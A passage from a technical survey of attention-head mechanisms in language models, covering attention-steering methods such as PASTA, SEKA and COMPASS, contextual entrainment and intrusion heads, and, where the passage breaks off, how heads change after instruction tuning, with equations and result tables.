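The Hapax model lost much less of its ability to learn from examples. On 34 few-shot tasks that require a new answer, such as naming capitals or translating words, it averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the researchers excluded examples with the same answer as the new case, the Hapax model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model only 15.1%. On three tasks about whole sentences, the ordinary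 model fell from 39.2% to 4.7%, which suggests that much of its earlier success came from copying.

The Hapax model's lead on the stricter test may overstate its ability to infer rules. Its training made it less likely to repeat text, which is itself an advantage on a test where repeating an earlier answer is always wrong. The more reliable result is that the two models scored about equally on the original prompts and began to improve on the stricter test at similar points in training.

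The Hapax model still had copying heads, but fewer. Only one of its heads scored above 80% for attending to the token that followed an earlier match, compared with 12 of 128 in the ordinary model. Of the ten Hapax heads with the highest attention scores on this measure, six lowered the model's score for the token they attended to. Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model and still mattered for few-shot tasks.

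The results also indicate that the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token, mostly tracks copying. Over training, the Hapax model's score on this measure got worse even as the model learned to use examples. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the score only for tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's score no longer improved suddenly, and the two models no longer differed significantly.

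The main comparison uses only one training run per method and models with low accuracy, although a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Hapax also did worse than the ordinary model on tasks where the answer has to come directly from the prompt, in all but one of the cases where the difference was significant.

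## Shifting attention towards marked evidence

In *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024) introduced PASTA, a form of attention steering first released in 2023. The user marks the important words, much as a writer would bold them, and PASTA makes chosen heads attend more to them.

### Multiplying the attention weights

If $G$ is the set of marked tokens, PASTA multiplies the attention weight of every other token by a small number $\alpha$ in each chosen head. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one:

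$$a'_{ij} = \begin{cases} a_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in G \\ \alpha\, a_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in G} a_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin G} a_{ij}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.01. Suppose a head gives the evidence 0.10 of its attention and everything else 0.90. Multiplying 0.90 by 0.01 leaves 0.009, so the weights now add up to 0.109. After rescaling, the evidence has 0.10/0.109, or 0.917, of the attention.

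Adding $\ln 100$, about 4.6, to the evidence's scores before the softmax does the same. The softmax takes the exponential of each score, so this addition multiplies the evidence's share by 100 before rescaling. That share becomes 10, against 0.90 for everything else, and rescaling gives 10/10.9, which is again 0.917.

The result depends on how much attention the evidence had before. A head that gave it only 0.001 of its attention ends up giving it 0.09, so PASTA mostly strengthens attention that a head already gives.

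Multiplication also keeps the proportions among the marked words. If two of them have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, the first still gets four times as much attention as the second. Adding 1 to each weight after the softmax would give 1.08 and 1.02, which are nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues rejected that kind of addition for this reason.

### Choosing heads by trial steering

PASTA selects heads by their effect on answers. The researchers steered one head at a time on about 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by the model's performance on each task, and kept those near the top of all four rankings. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, so the search takes about four million trials, but it only has to be done once per model.

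In the first task, the model had to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. The second was to replace "he" and "she" with "they". The third was to give the occupation of someone whose biography stated it in the first sentence, and the fourth used CounterFact.

The rankings agreed only moderately. In LLaMA-7B, the top 400 heads for each task had 53 in common, while unrelated rankings would share about 24. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, the top 250 had 52 in common, while unrelated rankings would share about 43. This overlap is fairly weak evidence that the same heads suit every task, especially in GPT-J.

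Restricting the change to some heads did matter. Steering all of LLaMA-7B's heads made it worse at producing JSON than steering none. Steering more of the highly ranked heads improved the format at first, but eventually made the answers less accurate. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

### Results on contradictory facts

The CounterFact prompts gave both an old and a new fact, such as that Kevin Garnett was previously a basketball player but is currently a baseball player. The researchers marked the new one. These are the percentages of prompts for which the model considered the new answer more likely than the old one, with the original question and with reworded ones:

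| Method | LLaMA-7B, original | LLaMA-7B, reworded | GPT-J, original | GPT-J, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.5 | 52.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 |
| Asterisks around the new fact | 57.7 | 50.5 | 44.5 | 45.1 |
| Three solved examples | 87.5 | 49.8 | 68.3 | 38.2 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 99.6 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 |

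PASTA worked almost perfectly even when the heads were chosen without using CounterFact. However, the conflict in CounterFact is easier than the one about Poland and London, because the prompt also states the old answer. PASTA takes attention away from that statement, so the model may just be choosing the marked statement over the unmarked one. The measure also compares only two probabilities and doesn't require the model to write the new answer.

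On the other tasks, PASTA raised LLaMA-7B's share of valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6% and its accuracy on biographies from 87.4% to 95.3%. GPT-J's valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also contained the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The model followed the marked instruction about format but apparently used the unmarked biography less.

### Editing keys to keep attention fast

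PASTA needs the full table of attention weights, which for a prompt of 4,362 tokens has about 19 million entries per head. Fast attention code such as FlashAttention works in small blocks and never stores this table, so it can't run with PASTA. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which avoids this conflict by changing the keys of the marked tokens before the model computes attention.

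SEKA first learns which directions in a head's keys go with relevance. The researchers pair a passage with a question it answers, with an unrelated question and with no question, and record the keys of the answer's tokens each time. If $H$ contains the $N$ keys recorded without a question and $H^+$ those recorded with the relevant one, they calculate

$$\Omega^+ = \frac{H^{\top} H^+}{N}$$

The strongest directions in this matrix's singular value decomposition define a projection matrix $P$. When someone marks a token, SEKA changes its key $k_j$ to

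$$k'_j = k_j + g\,P k_j$$

where $g$ sets the strength. The full method also adds a second projection, learned from the unrelated questions. SEKA edits only those heads whose keys differ enough between the relevant and the unrelated question, so it doesn't need trial steering to choose them.

If a key is (3, 4), $P$ keeps only the first number and $g$ is 0.5, the new key is (4.5, 4). For a query of (1, 0), the dot product rises from 3 to 4.5, but for (0, 1) it stays at 4. For (−1, 0), it falls from −3 to −4.5, so this head would attend less to the marked word, an effect PASTA never has.

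Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, argue that the strongest directions in $\Omega^+$ may occur in any text, relevant or not. Their method uses the difference between the two conditions:

$$\Omega_\Delta = \frac{H^{\top}(H^+ - H^-)}{N}$$

Here $H^-$ contains the keys recorded with the unrelated question. A direction that contributes equally in both conditions cancels out. PRISM-Δ also replaces SEKA's cut-off for choosing heads with a weight

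$$w = \ln\left(1 + e^{D-\delta}\right)$$

where $D$ is the average distance between a head's keys in the two conditions and $\delta$ is a setting. The weight multiplies $g$.

The researchers say this gives weaker heads less influence, but the effect is small. In Qwen3-4B, $D$ averages 0.137, and they set $\delta$ to 0.08 for biographies. An average head then gets a weight of 0.72, a head with $D = 0$ gets 0.65, and one with twice the average $D$ gets 0.79. PRISM-Δ therefore comes close to steering every head equally. Giving all heads a weight of 1 reduced accuracy on biographies only from 92.4% to 91.4%, so the choice of heads seems to matter little for gentle edits on this task.

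### SEKA and PRISM-Δ against PASTA

Both papers report results on CounterFact for the same five models. These are the percentages of prompts for which the model preferred the new answer:

| Model | No change | PASTA | SEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.0 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.0 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.6 | 76.8 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.0 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
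| Gemma3-12B | 45.3 | 68.3 | 98.9 | 98.9 |

PASTA did much worse in some of these models than in LLaMA-7B, even though Li and colleagues report the best of three configurations. Results on biographies were closer. In Qwen3-14B, putting asterisks around the relevant sentence gave 90.9%, compared with 88.5% for PASTA, 90.3% for SEKA and 91.7% for PRISM-Δ. PASTA gave the best result in Gemma3-12B, with 94.7%.

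CounterFact is a weak test of whether the learned directions matter. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random ones in Qwen3-4B, SEKA still scored 95.0%. Even a random projection enlarges part of a key, so on average it strengthens any match that a query already has with the marked word. But with random directions and no selection of heads, the same model scored 42.0 for changing pronouns, compared with 93.1 without steering. In Gemma3-12B, random directions were much less effective even on CounterFact, where SEKA scored 63.1% with them.

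The newer methods also help with long prompts. Models often overlook an answer in the middle of 30 passages, so Li and colleagues marked roughly passages 5 to 25. SEKA greatly improved accuracy when the answer was there, while PASTA generally lowered it. Marking all 30 passages with SEKA could make the original problem slightly worse. When Ge and colleagues repeated the test with seven positions for the answer, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 46.7% to 50.3% with SEKA and to 52.7% with PRISM-Δ.

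SEKA adds almost no delay. On long prompts, Qwen3-8B took 0.55 seconds per example without steering, 0.58 with SEKA and 1.58 with PASTA. Peak memory for a batch of ten was about 28 GB with or without SEKA and 51 GB with PASTA. PRISM-Δ uses about as much memory as SEKA, but it made the model 26% slower in Ge and colleagues' own test.

Both methods make the output more repetitive. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's fluency score, which measures the variety of word sequences, fell from 4.64 to 3.68 with SEKA and to 4.13 with PRISM-Δ. Ge and colleagues also tried editing the values, which carry what a head reads from a token. Editing only the values kept fluency at 4.67 but gave just 82.4% accuracy. Editing both keys and values gave almost the same accuracy and fluency as editing keys alone, but on CounterFact with Gemma3-12B, editing both lowered the result from 98.9% to 93.4%.

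The best value of $g$ varied widely. For PRISM-Δ, it was around 0.4 for biographies and between 1.1 and 6 for CounterFact. For pronouns in Gemma3-12B, it was −0.3, which shrinks the chosen part of the key. Each new model and task therefore needs labelled examples to tune $g$.

### Adjusting the strength during generation

The strength of these interventions stays fixed while the model writes. Sahay, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, instead adjust it at each token, according to how much the heads are relying on the context. If a head gives the context a share $p$ of its attention, its context reliance score is

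$$c = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A head that gives a tenth of its attention to the context ($p = 0.10$) scores −2.2, and one that gives half scores 0. A classifier uses the changes in all the heads' scores over the last 4, 8 and 16 tokens to estimate the risk that the model is writing something the context doesn't support. Its area under the curve was 0.79 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset.

A controller of the kind used in thermostats turns this risk into a steering strength. If $e_t$ is the amount by which the smoothed risk exceeds a threshold at token $t$, the strength is

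$$\rho_t = 0.8\, e_t + 0.2 \sum_{s \le t} e_s$$

If the risk is 0.3 above the threshold for two tokens, the strength is 0.30 for the first token and 0.36 for the second, before further limits on how fast it can change are applied. The sum makes the controller respond more strongly when the risk persists. The general formula has a third term for sudden changes, but the researchers set it to zero.

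COMPASS adds this strength to the context's scores in up to 16 heads per layer, in the upper half of the model. The strength is at most 1, so it can multiply the context's attention by at most 2.7 before rescaling, which would raise the context's share of attention from 0.10 to 0.23. As printed, the algorithm also divides the strength among the selected heads in a layer. If 16 heads split it equally, the factor would be at most about 1.06, compared with 100 in PASTA.

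The algorithm favours heads that already attend to the context more than others in their layer, along with heads that were important to the classifier. It therefore strengthens heads that use the context instead of correcting those that don't, although the paper's abstract describes the method as finding heads that neglect the context.

COMPASS lowered the rate of unsupported answers by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points across four models and four datasets. Sahay and colleagues list random heads and two other methods as baselines, but their results table compares COMPASS only with the unmodified models. Without the other comparisons, it is hard to judge how much the controller and the choice of heads help.

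### Where the added attention comes from

A head's attention weights always sum to one, so giving more attention to the evidence means giving less to something else. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, measured where the extra attention came from in models that process audio recordings. Six people spoke in turn, and the models had to describe what one of them talked about. Without help, the models described the right speaker's topic in only 6% to 16% of trials.

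Das chose 100 heads in each model, added a number $B$ to their scores for the target speaker's segment and subtracted $B$ from their scores for the other five segments. With a very large $B$, the models described the target speaker in 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. In Ultravox, one of the three models, $B = 5$ was enough to reach 98.7%.

At that strength, only 0.173 of the attention gained by the target came from the other speakers. The prompt's text supplied 0.416 and the attention sink 0.412. At $B = 2$, where the steering had not reached its full effect, 0.821 came from the other speakers. An invented example shows why the source changes:

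| | Target | Other speakers | Prompt text | Sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| $B = 2$ | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| $B = 5$ | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The other speakers receive only 0.15 of the attention to begin with, and most of that is gone at $B = 2$. Any further gain has to come from the prompt and the sink, even though the edit doesn't change their scores. Losing attention to the prompt could make a head miss part of the question. Taking attention from the sink may matter too, because a head that attends mostly to the sink probably writes little, and steering makes it write more.

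PASTA has the same problem because it reduces attention to everything unmarked. In the earlier example, the evidence's share of attention rose from 0.10 to 0.917, which left only 0.083 for all the other tokens combined.

Das's results also depended heavily on how the heads were chosen. Ranking Ultravox's heads by how much they attended to the requested segment produced a set that steered only 1.7% of trials correctly, while ranking them by the share of their audio attention that went to that segment produced one that steered 99.0%. The two sets shared four heads but were spread across different layers, so depth may explain part of the difference. Five random sets of 29 heads, matched by layer, steered between 0.8% and 65.0% of trials correctly, so a single random set is a poor control.

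### Ordinary steering can draw attention away

Methods that aim to change a model's behaviour can shift attention too. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal states to encourage something such as truthfulness. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied a version that adds a vector $r$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to a head's queries. This changes the attention score of token $j$ by

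$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The softmax would cancel the change if it were the same for every token, but keys differ, so some tokens gain attention and others lose it. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens usually received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest. In one mathematics problem, the steered model incorrectly wrote that the prompt didn't give the price of a pizza.

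Their remedy, SKOP, records the differences between the keys of strongly and weakly attended tokens on ordinary tasks. It finds the main directions of these differences, stores them as the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes them from the steering vector:

$$\tilde r = r - U U^{\top} r$$

Suppose an important token has the key (3, 1), an unimportant one has (1, 1), and $r$ is (−1, 2). Ignoring $\lambda$ and $\sqrt{d}$, steering lowers the important token's score by 1 and raises the unimportant token's by 1. The keys differ only in the first number, so SKOP changes $r$ to (0, 2). Both scores now rise by 2, so the tokens' relative attention stays the same. SKOP does this only in the 20% of heads most at risk of losing attention to important tokens.

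These are results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The last row comes from a separate test in which steering made the model put its answers in quotation marks:

| Test | No steering | Ordinary query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Finding a needle in 16,000 tokens | 97.8 | 72.6 | 88.2 |

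SKOP prevents most of the damage while keeping almost all the gain in truthfulness. The comparison somewhat disadvantages ordinary steering, because Luo and colleagues chose the strength that changed behaviour most, regardless of its effect on other tasks.

SKOP protects the tokens that a head attended to before steering, so it would not necessarily make PASTA safer. This protection helps if the model was already attending to the evidence, but if the model was overlooking it, SKOP could preserve that mistake.

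### Marking the right words

PASTA, SEKA and PRISM-Δ require the evidence to be marked. In most of the tests above, the dataset supplied the correct span, but a user with a long document may not know where the answer is. COMPASS avoids this requirement by strengthening attention to the whole context, relevant or not.

Ge and colleagues tested three search programs for marking the evidence that PRISM-Δ uses. On biographies with Qwen3-4B, the best program found 76% of the correct span and raised accuracy from 79.8% to 90.9%, compared with 92.4% for perfect marking. The weakest found 58% and raised accuracy to 86.4%. In a separate test, replacing a fifth of the marked tokens with irrelevant ones reduced accuracy to 89.8%. Imperfect marking can therefore help, at least when the rest of the biography doesn't contradict the answer.

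Other tasks allow more specialised ways of finding the evidence. For questions about deliberately obscured code, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, use program analysis to mark the statements that affect the output. They acknowledge that the result may be incomplete or noisy. The evidence was easier to find in Nguyen and colleagues' intervention on logic problems, because numbered tags already showed where each rule began.

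Even perfect marking doesn't ensure that the model will use the evidence. When the suppressing heads that Ortu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small attended more to the evidence, the model became less likely to follow it. Trial steering can exclude such heads, but only if they behave the same way on the new prompt as in the trials. Steering also works whether or not the marked words are true, so if a search program marks a planted falsehood as relevant, the model could become more likely to repeat it.

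## Heads that let irrelevant or misleading context in

A prompt may contain falsehoods, as well as plenty of text that has nothing to do with the question, such as the weaker results of a web search. An intervention that makes a model rely more on the evidence in its prompt may also strengthen the influence of the falsehoods and the irrelevant text.

### How a stray word gains probability

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that language models give a higher score to words that have appeared in the prompt, even when irrelevant to the question. They call this contextual entrainment. Llama-3.1-8B normally completes "Greece is located on the continent of" with "Europe". If the prompt first states that Iraq is located on the continent of Asia, "Asia" becomes the most likely answer, even though that statement is true and doesn't mention Greece.

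An induction head could explain this example, because both sentences contain the words "is located on the continent of". But placing the single word "Asia" before the question also makes that answer more likely, even though that prompt has no repeated phrase for an induction head to match.

The researchers measured the effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, using 15 types of relation. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are the average changes in logits, with examples of text placed before a question about the colour of mangoes on the inside:

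| Added text | Example | Distracting word | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relation, another subject | "On the inside, bananas are white." | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| Unrelated statement | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | +4.9 | −1.2 |
| One random word | "Promotion" | +4.0 | −1.2 |

The distracting words usually start with a very low probability, so most remain unlikely. A random word's probability rose from 0.03% to 0.35% on average, while the right answer's fell from 38% to 34%.

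A statement about another subject can even help, because it shows what kind of answer the question requires. For "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama's five most likely continuations included "love" and "football" but not "Spanish". When a sentence saying that Russian is the primary language in Russia came before the prompt, "Spanish" became the most likely continuation.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones in all five models. These statements concerned a different subject from the question, such as green bananas before a question about mangoes, so they did not create a knowledge conflict.

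A model that resists false claims can still be swayed by irrelevant words. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *Better and Worse with Scale* that the largest models in two older families resisted false claims four times as well as the smallest but were twice as prone to copying arbitrary tokens.

### Switching off entrainment heads

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads a switch and used gradient descent to learn which ones to turn off. If $r_h$ is the probability that head $h$ is off, the search essentially minimises

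$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(\text{distractor}) - \ell(\text{correct}) + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} r_h$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit, $H$ is the set of all heads and $\lambda$ controls the penalty for turning off many of them. Because the search tests heads together, it can account for heads that compensate for one another, which a ranking of individual heads can't.

The search selected between 30 and 110 heads for each of the 15 relations, including 36 for capital cities. In one prompt, a false statement that Moscow is the capital of Germany came before a question about Nigeria's capital. Turning off the 36 heads moved "Berlin" from second place among the possible next tokens to 53rd, and "Moscow" from fourth to 68th.

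Across the test prompts about capitals, the right answer scored 10.8 higher than the distracting word without the added statement and 7.7 higher with it. Turning off the heads increased the gap to 13.2, more than undoing the distraction. However, Llama already ranked the right capital first in almost every test prompt, so the change in scores hardly affected its answers.

The damage to other abilities seems modest but is hard to judge. Accuracy on ten subjects from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, fell from 56.3% to 55.5%. On questions about which country a landmark is in, the share of correct first choices fell from 72.0% to 54.5%. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unstable because a question can have several valid answers, and they prefer to check whether the expected answer is in the top three or top ten. But for the altered model, the top-three figure equals the top-ten figure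 for each of the 15 relations, which suggests an error in the table.

The 36 heads are also not the only set that works. Five further searches on capitals selected 60 to 96 heads each. Any two of these sets shared 32% to 55% of their combined heads, compared with 3% to 5% expected by chance.

### Shared heads and specific heads

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation, although turning off the heads found for capitals also reduced entrainment on other relations. On currencies, turning off the capitals heads raised the right answer's lead from 4.7 to 9.0, while turning off the heads found for currencies raised it to 11.7.

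Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, looked for heads shared across relations. They ran a separate search on each of 16 relations and kept the heads that were turned off in at least eight searches. These were 2% to 4% of all heads. They report that turning these heads off reduces entrainment without hurting the model's performance. However, their measure of entrainment, the probability of repeating a whole sentence, probably includes ordinary induction.

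*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* tests transfer in more detail. Its 19 relation types fall into four families: associations, such as sports and their equipment; attributes, such as colour; parts and wholes; and categories, such as sparrows and birds. Every distracting statement is true, concerns another subject and has the same form as the question. The main results cover the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts that met two conditions: Llama-3.1-8B put the right answer ahead without the distracting statement, and adding the statement reduced that lead by at least 0.5.

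The researchers set the outputs of 80 heads to zero and calculated what fraction of the lost lead returned. If a statement reduced the lead from 6 to 2 and ablation raised it to 5, the recovery would be 0.75. A recovery above 1 means the lead ended up larger than it was without the distraction.

| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Chosen on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Chosen on the tested relation | 1.40 |
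| Chosen on the tested relation's family | 1.31 |
| Same family, excluding heads from the mixed set | 0.96 |
| Heads that the searches rarely selected | 0.08 |
| Random heads | −0.09 |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.32 |

Heads chosen on one relation still recovered an average of 0.84 on relations from other families and 0.96 on other relations in the same family. Most of the effect transfers even between unrelated subjects. The extra recovery within a family is small and uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.24.

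On average, the mixed set shared 33 heads with each set chosen on a single relation, while random sets would share about six. The paper also emphasises that 75 of the 80 mixed heads appeared in at least one single-relation set. That figure is less impressive, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of them.

The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Transfer was stronger within a family than between families, by 24% in Mistral and 23% in Qwen. Heads again worked best on the relation used to choose them.

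Removing heads chosen on many relations also caused less damage. Without distracting text, Llama had the right answer among its top three for 82.9% of facts. This figure was 84.1% after removing the heads chosen on many relations, but 72.3% after removing those chosen on capitals. A search on one relation may select heads that help recall facts as well as heads that copy distractors.

The mixed set had no visible effect on few-shot spelling correction and translation, but the right answer was in the model's top ten every time, so small losses wouldn't show. On harder tasks with invented mappings, the model's first choice was still correct 31.6% of the time, but the right answer was in its top ten 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%. These checks don't test whether the model can still take an answer from a passage, the ability that an intervention against copying seems most likely to damage.

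### Separating intrusion heads from heads that read evidence

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, concentrated on text that offers no answer at all. They illustrate how different kinds of text change the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is":

| Kind of text | Added text | Change for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| True evidence | "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
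| False evidence | "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |
| Same relation, another subject | "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant statement | "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| Random word | "Calculator." | −0.2 |

Irrelevant text isn't always harmful. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant statements raised the right answer's logit by an average of 0.5.

The researchers define intrusion heads as heads that attend to the irrelevant text and also contribute less to the right answer when that text is present. If $a_h$ is the share of attention that head $h$ pays to the irrelevant text from the last position, and $c_h$ is its direct contribution to the right answer's logit, the score is

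$$s(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[a_h \max\left(0,\; c_h^{\text{question only}} - c_h^{\text{with irrelevant text}}\right)\right]$$

A head that gives the text 30% of its attention and whose contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 scores 0.15. A head that copies "Computers" but whose contribution to "Berlin" doesn't fall scores zero.

Intrusion heads promote words such as "Computers" by attending to the irrelevant text. "Berlin" loses support mostly because the heads take less useful information from the rest of the prompt, rather than because their output directly suppresses it. Attention steering had a similar side effect in Das's experiments.

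To avoid heads that read evidence, Kukreja and colleagues also calculated a retrieval score for each head, based on how much it attends to the answer in a helpful sentence and how strongly it promotes that answer. In each of five models, three to six of the top 20 intrusion heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads. The researchers excluded heads with high retrieval scores from their main intervention.

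When the prompt contained a helpful sentence, blocking 20 of the remaining intrusion heads from reading it lowered the right answer's log-probability by at most 0.024. Blocking 14 to 17 retrieval heads lowered that log-probability by 0.075 to 0.189. This supports the separation between intrusion heads and retrieval heads, but many of the sentences give facts the model may already know, such as Germany's capital, so it could often answer without reading them.

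Intrusion heads may also differ from entrainment heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads are among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This is weak evidence, because two random sets of these sizes would have no heads in common about half the time. The two sets differ more clearly in position, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the layers, compared with 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

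### Masking about ten heads

The intervention stops the last position from attending to the context in about ten heads per model, or roughly 1% of all heads. These heads stay active and can still attend to the question. If a head gave the context 20% of its attention before the block, the softmax multiplies its other attention weights by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25.

Kukreja and colleagues chose the heads using a factual recall task and used the same ones for four other tasks. Searching on each of those tasks would have selected at least nine of the same ten heads. The table shows the percentage of the accuracy lost to distracting text that was recovered. The set of 20 contains the heads with the highest intrusion scores, including those that also read evidence.

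| Task | Distracting text | 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC, school mathematics | Irrelevant quantities | 57.3 | 28.8 |
| GSM-IC, school mathematics | One irrelevant sentence | 58.5 | 27.8 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing two passages | Other Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5 | 29.5 |
| PubMedQA, medical questions | Other research abstracts | 63.3 | 35.9 |
| Average | | 56.9 | 30.5 |

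The paper's appendix gives lower figures for PubMedQA, 45.3% with 10 heads and 17.7% with 20. Using the 45.3% figure would reduce the average for 10 heads to about 52%.

The accuracies on HotpotQA show the size of the effect more directly. These are the results with eight irrelevant paragraphs, in per cent:

| Model | No added text | Added text | 10 heads masked | 20 heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
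| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 18 | 47 | 42 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 | 24 | 58 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 22 | 52 | 44 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 18 | 38 | 31 |

With four irrelevant paragraphs, the unmasked models had already lost 10 to 32 points, but masking ten heads changed accuracy by only −4 to +4 points. The masked Llama model scored 56% with six irrelevant paragraphs but 44% with four. The paper doesn't explain this difference, and it doesn't compare the accuracy results with those from masking ten random heads.

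On average, 97.6% of the lost accuracy came back when the entire residual stream at the last position, in one late layer, was replaced with the one from a run without the distracting text. Most of the damage is therefore reversible at that point in the model, but this method requires already knowing which text to leave out.

### When one head does both jobs

Kukreja and colleagues attribute the weaker result with 20 heads to the loss of heads that also read useful evidence. Suppose such a head adds 1.5 to the right answer's score when the prompt contains evidence and subtracts 1 when it contains only irrelevant text. Removing the head lowers that score by 1.5 in the first case and raises it by 1 in the second. Doubling its output does the reverse. No scaling factor improves both cases, so the best choice depends on how often prompts contain evidence. In this example, removing the head raises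 the average score only if fewer than 40% of prompts contain evidence.

The comparison of 10 heads with 20 doesn't prove this explanation, because the sets also differ in size. A fairer test would compare two sets of 20 heads on the same four tasks, one with heads that read evidence and one without. Results on factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B also complicate the explanation. Masking the larger set raised the right answer's logit by about 0.15 with irrelevant text and by 0.16 with a helpful sentence, while masking the smaller set had almost no effect in either case.

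Changing many heads at once gives better evidence for the trade-off. The researchers took all heads in the middle third of the layers and replaced their outputs at the last position with those from a prompt containing only the question. In every model except Qwen, this recovered 41% to 90% of the logit lost to irrelevant text but also removed 45% to 87% of the benefit of a helpful sentence.

Even the selective mask had this problem when a prompt contained both relevant and irrelevant text. Blocking the intrusion heads from reading the whole context made the right answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers also tried blocking only the irrelevant part, but someone must first identify that part, much as PASTA requires someone to mark the evidence.

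### Testing with true, false and irrelevant text

The studies use different kinds of text, so success in one doesn't predict success in another. Here, evidence means text that answers the question, rightly or wrongly.

| Study | True evidence | False evidence | Same relation, another subject | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | No | No | True and false | Yes |
| Liu and Chu | No | Yes | True | Opinions on another topic |
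| *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* | No | No | True | No |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but not for the mask | True, but not for the mask | Yes |

Yu and colleagues' experiments on capital cities relied on false evidence, as did most of Jin and colleagues' experiments. A test that uses only false evidence can't distinguish a model that follows a statement from one that copies a word in it, unless the test also includes negated statements like those in *Memory vs. Context?*.

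A better test would apply the same intervention to the same questions with true evidence, false evidence and irrelevant text, separately and mixed together. The true evidence should contain facts that the model could not have learned in training. For false evidence, the experimenter has to decide in advance whether the model should follow the prompt or its memory. Irrelevant text should not change the answer the model gives when it sees only the question. If an intervention makes the model use true evidence more but also repeat more irrelevant words, at least part of its effect is indiscriminate copying.

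## Whether the heads keep their role after tuning and on other inputs

Finding the right heads takes labelled examples and many runs of a model, so researchers would like to reuse the result. In Pythia-1.4b, Yu and colleagues found that head 15.7 is a memory head and that a factor of −0.7 worked best for it. Different parts of this result might carry over. Head 15.7 might still be a memory head after further training. An unrelated model might also have a memory head, but in another layer and under another number. The same factor might suit other models, though a model can keep the same heads and still need a different factor.

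### After instruction tuning

Developers often release a base model, trained only to predict text, along with an instruction-tuned version. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared the two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B. They asked whether tuning rewires a model, so that new heads determine whether it follows the prompt or its memory when the two conflict, or gates it, so that the same heads affect that choice with different strengths.

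The facts came from the work on JuICE. The researchers kept only those whose true and false answers were each a single token, which left 764 for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma. Most concern athletes and their sports, and only 20 of the 764 concern capitals. Each false claim appeared either as one terse sentence, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", or in a longer passage with invented supporting details. These are the shares of in-context answers, in per cent:

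| Model | Terse claim, base | Terse claim, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

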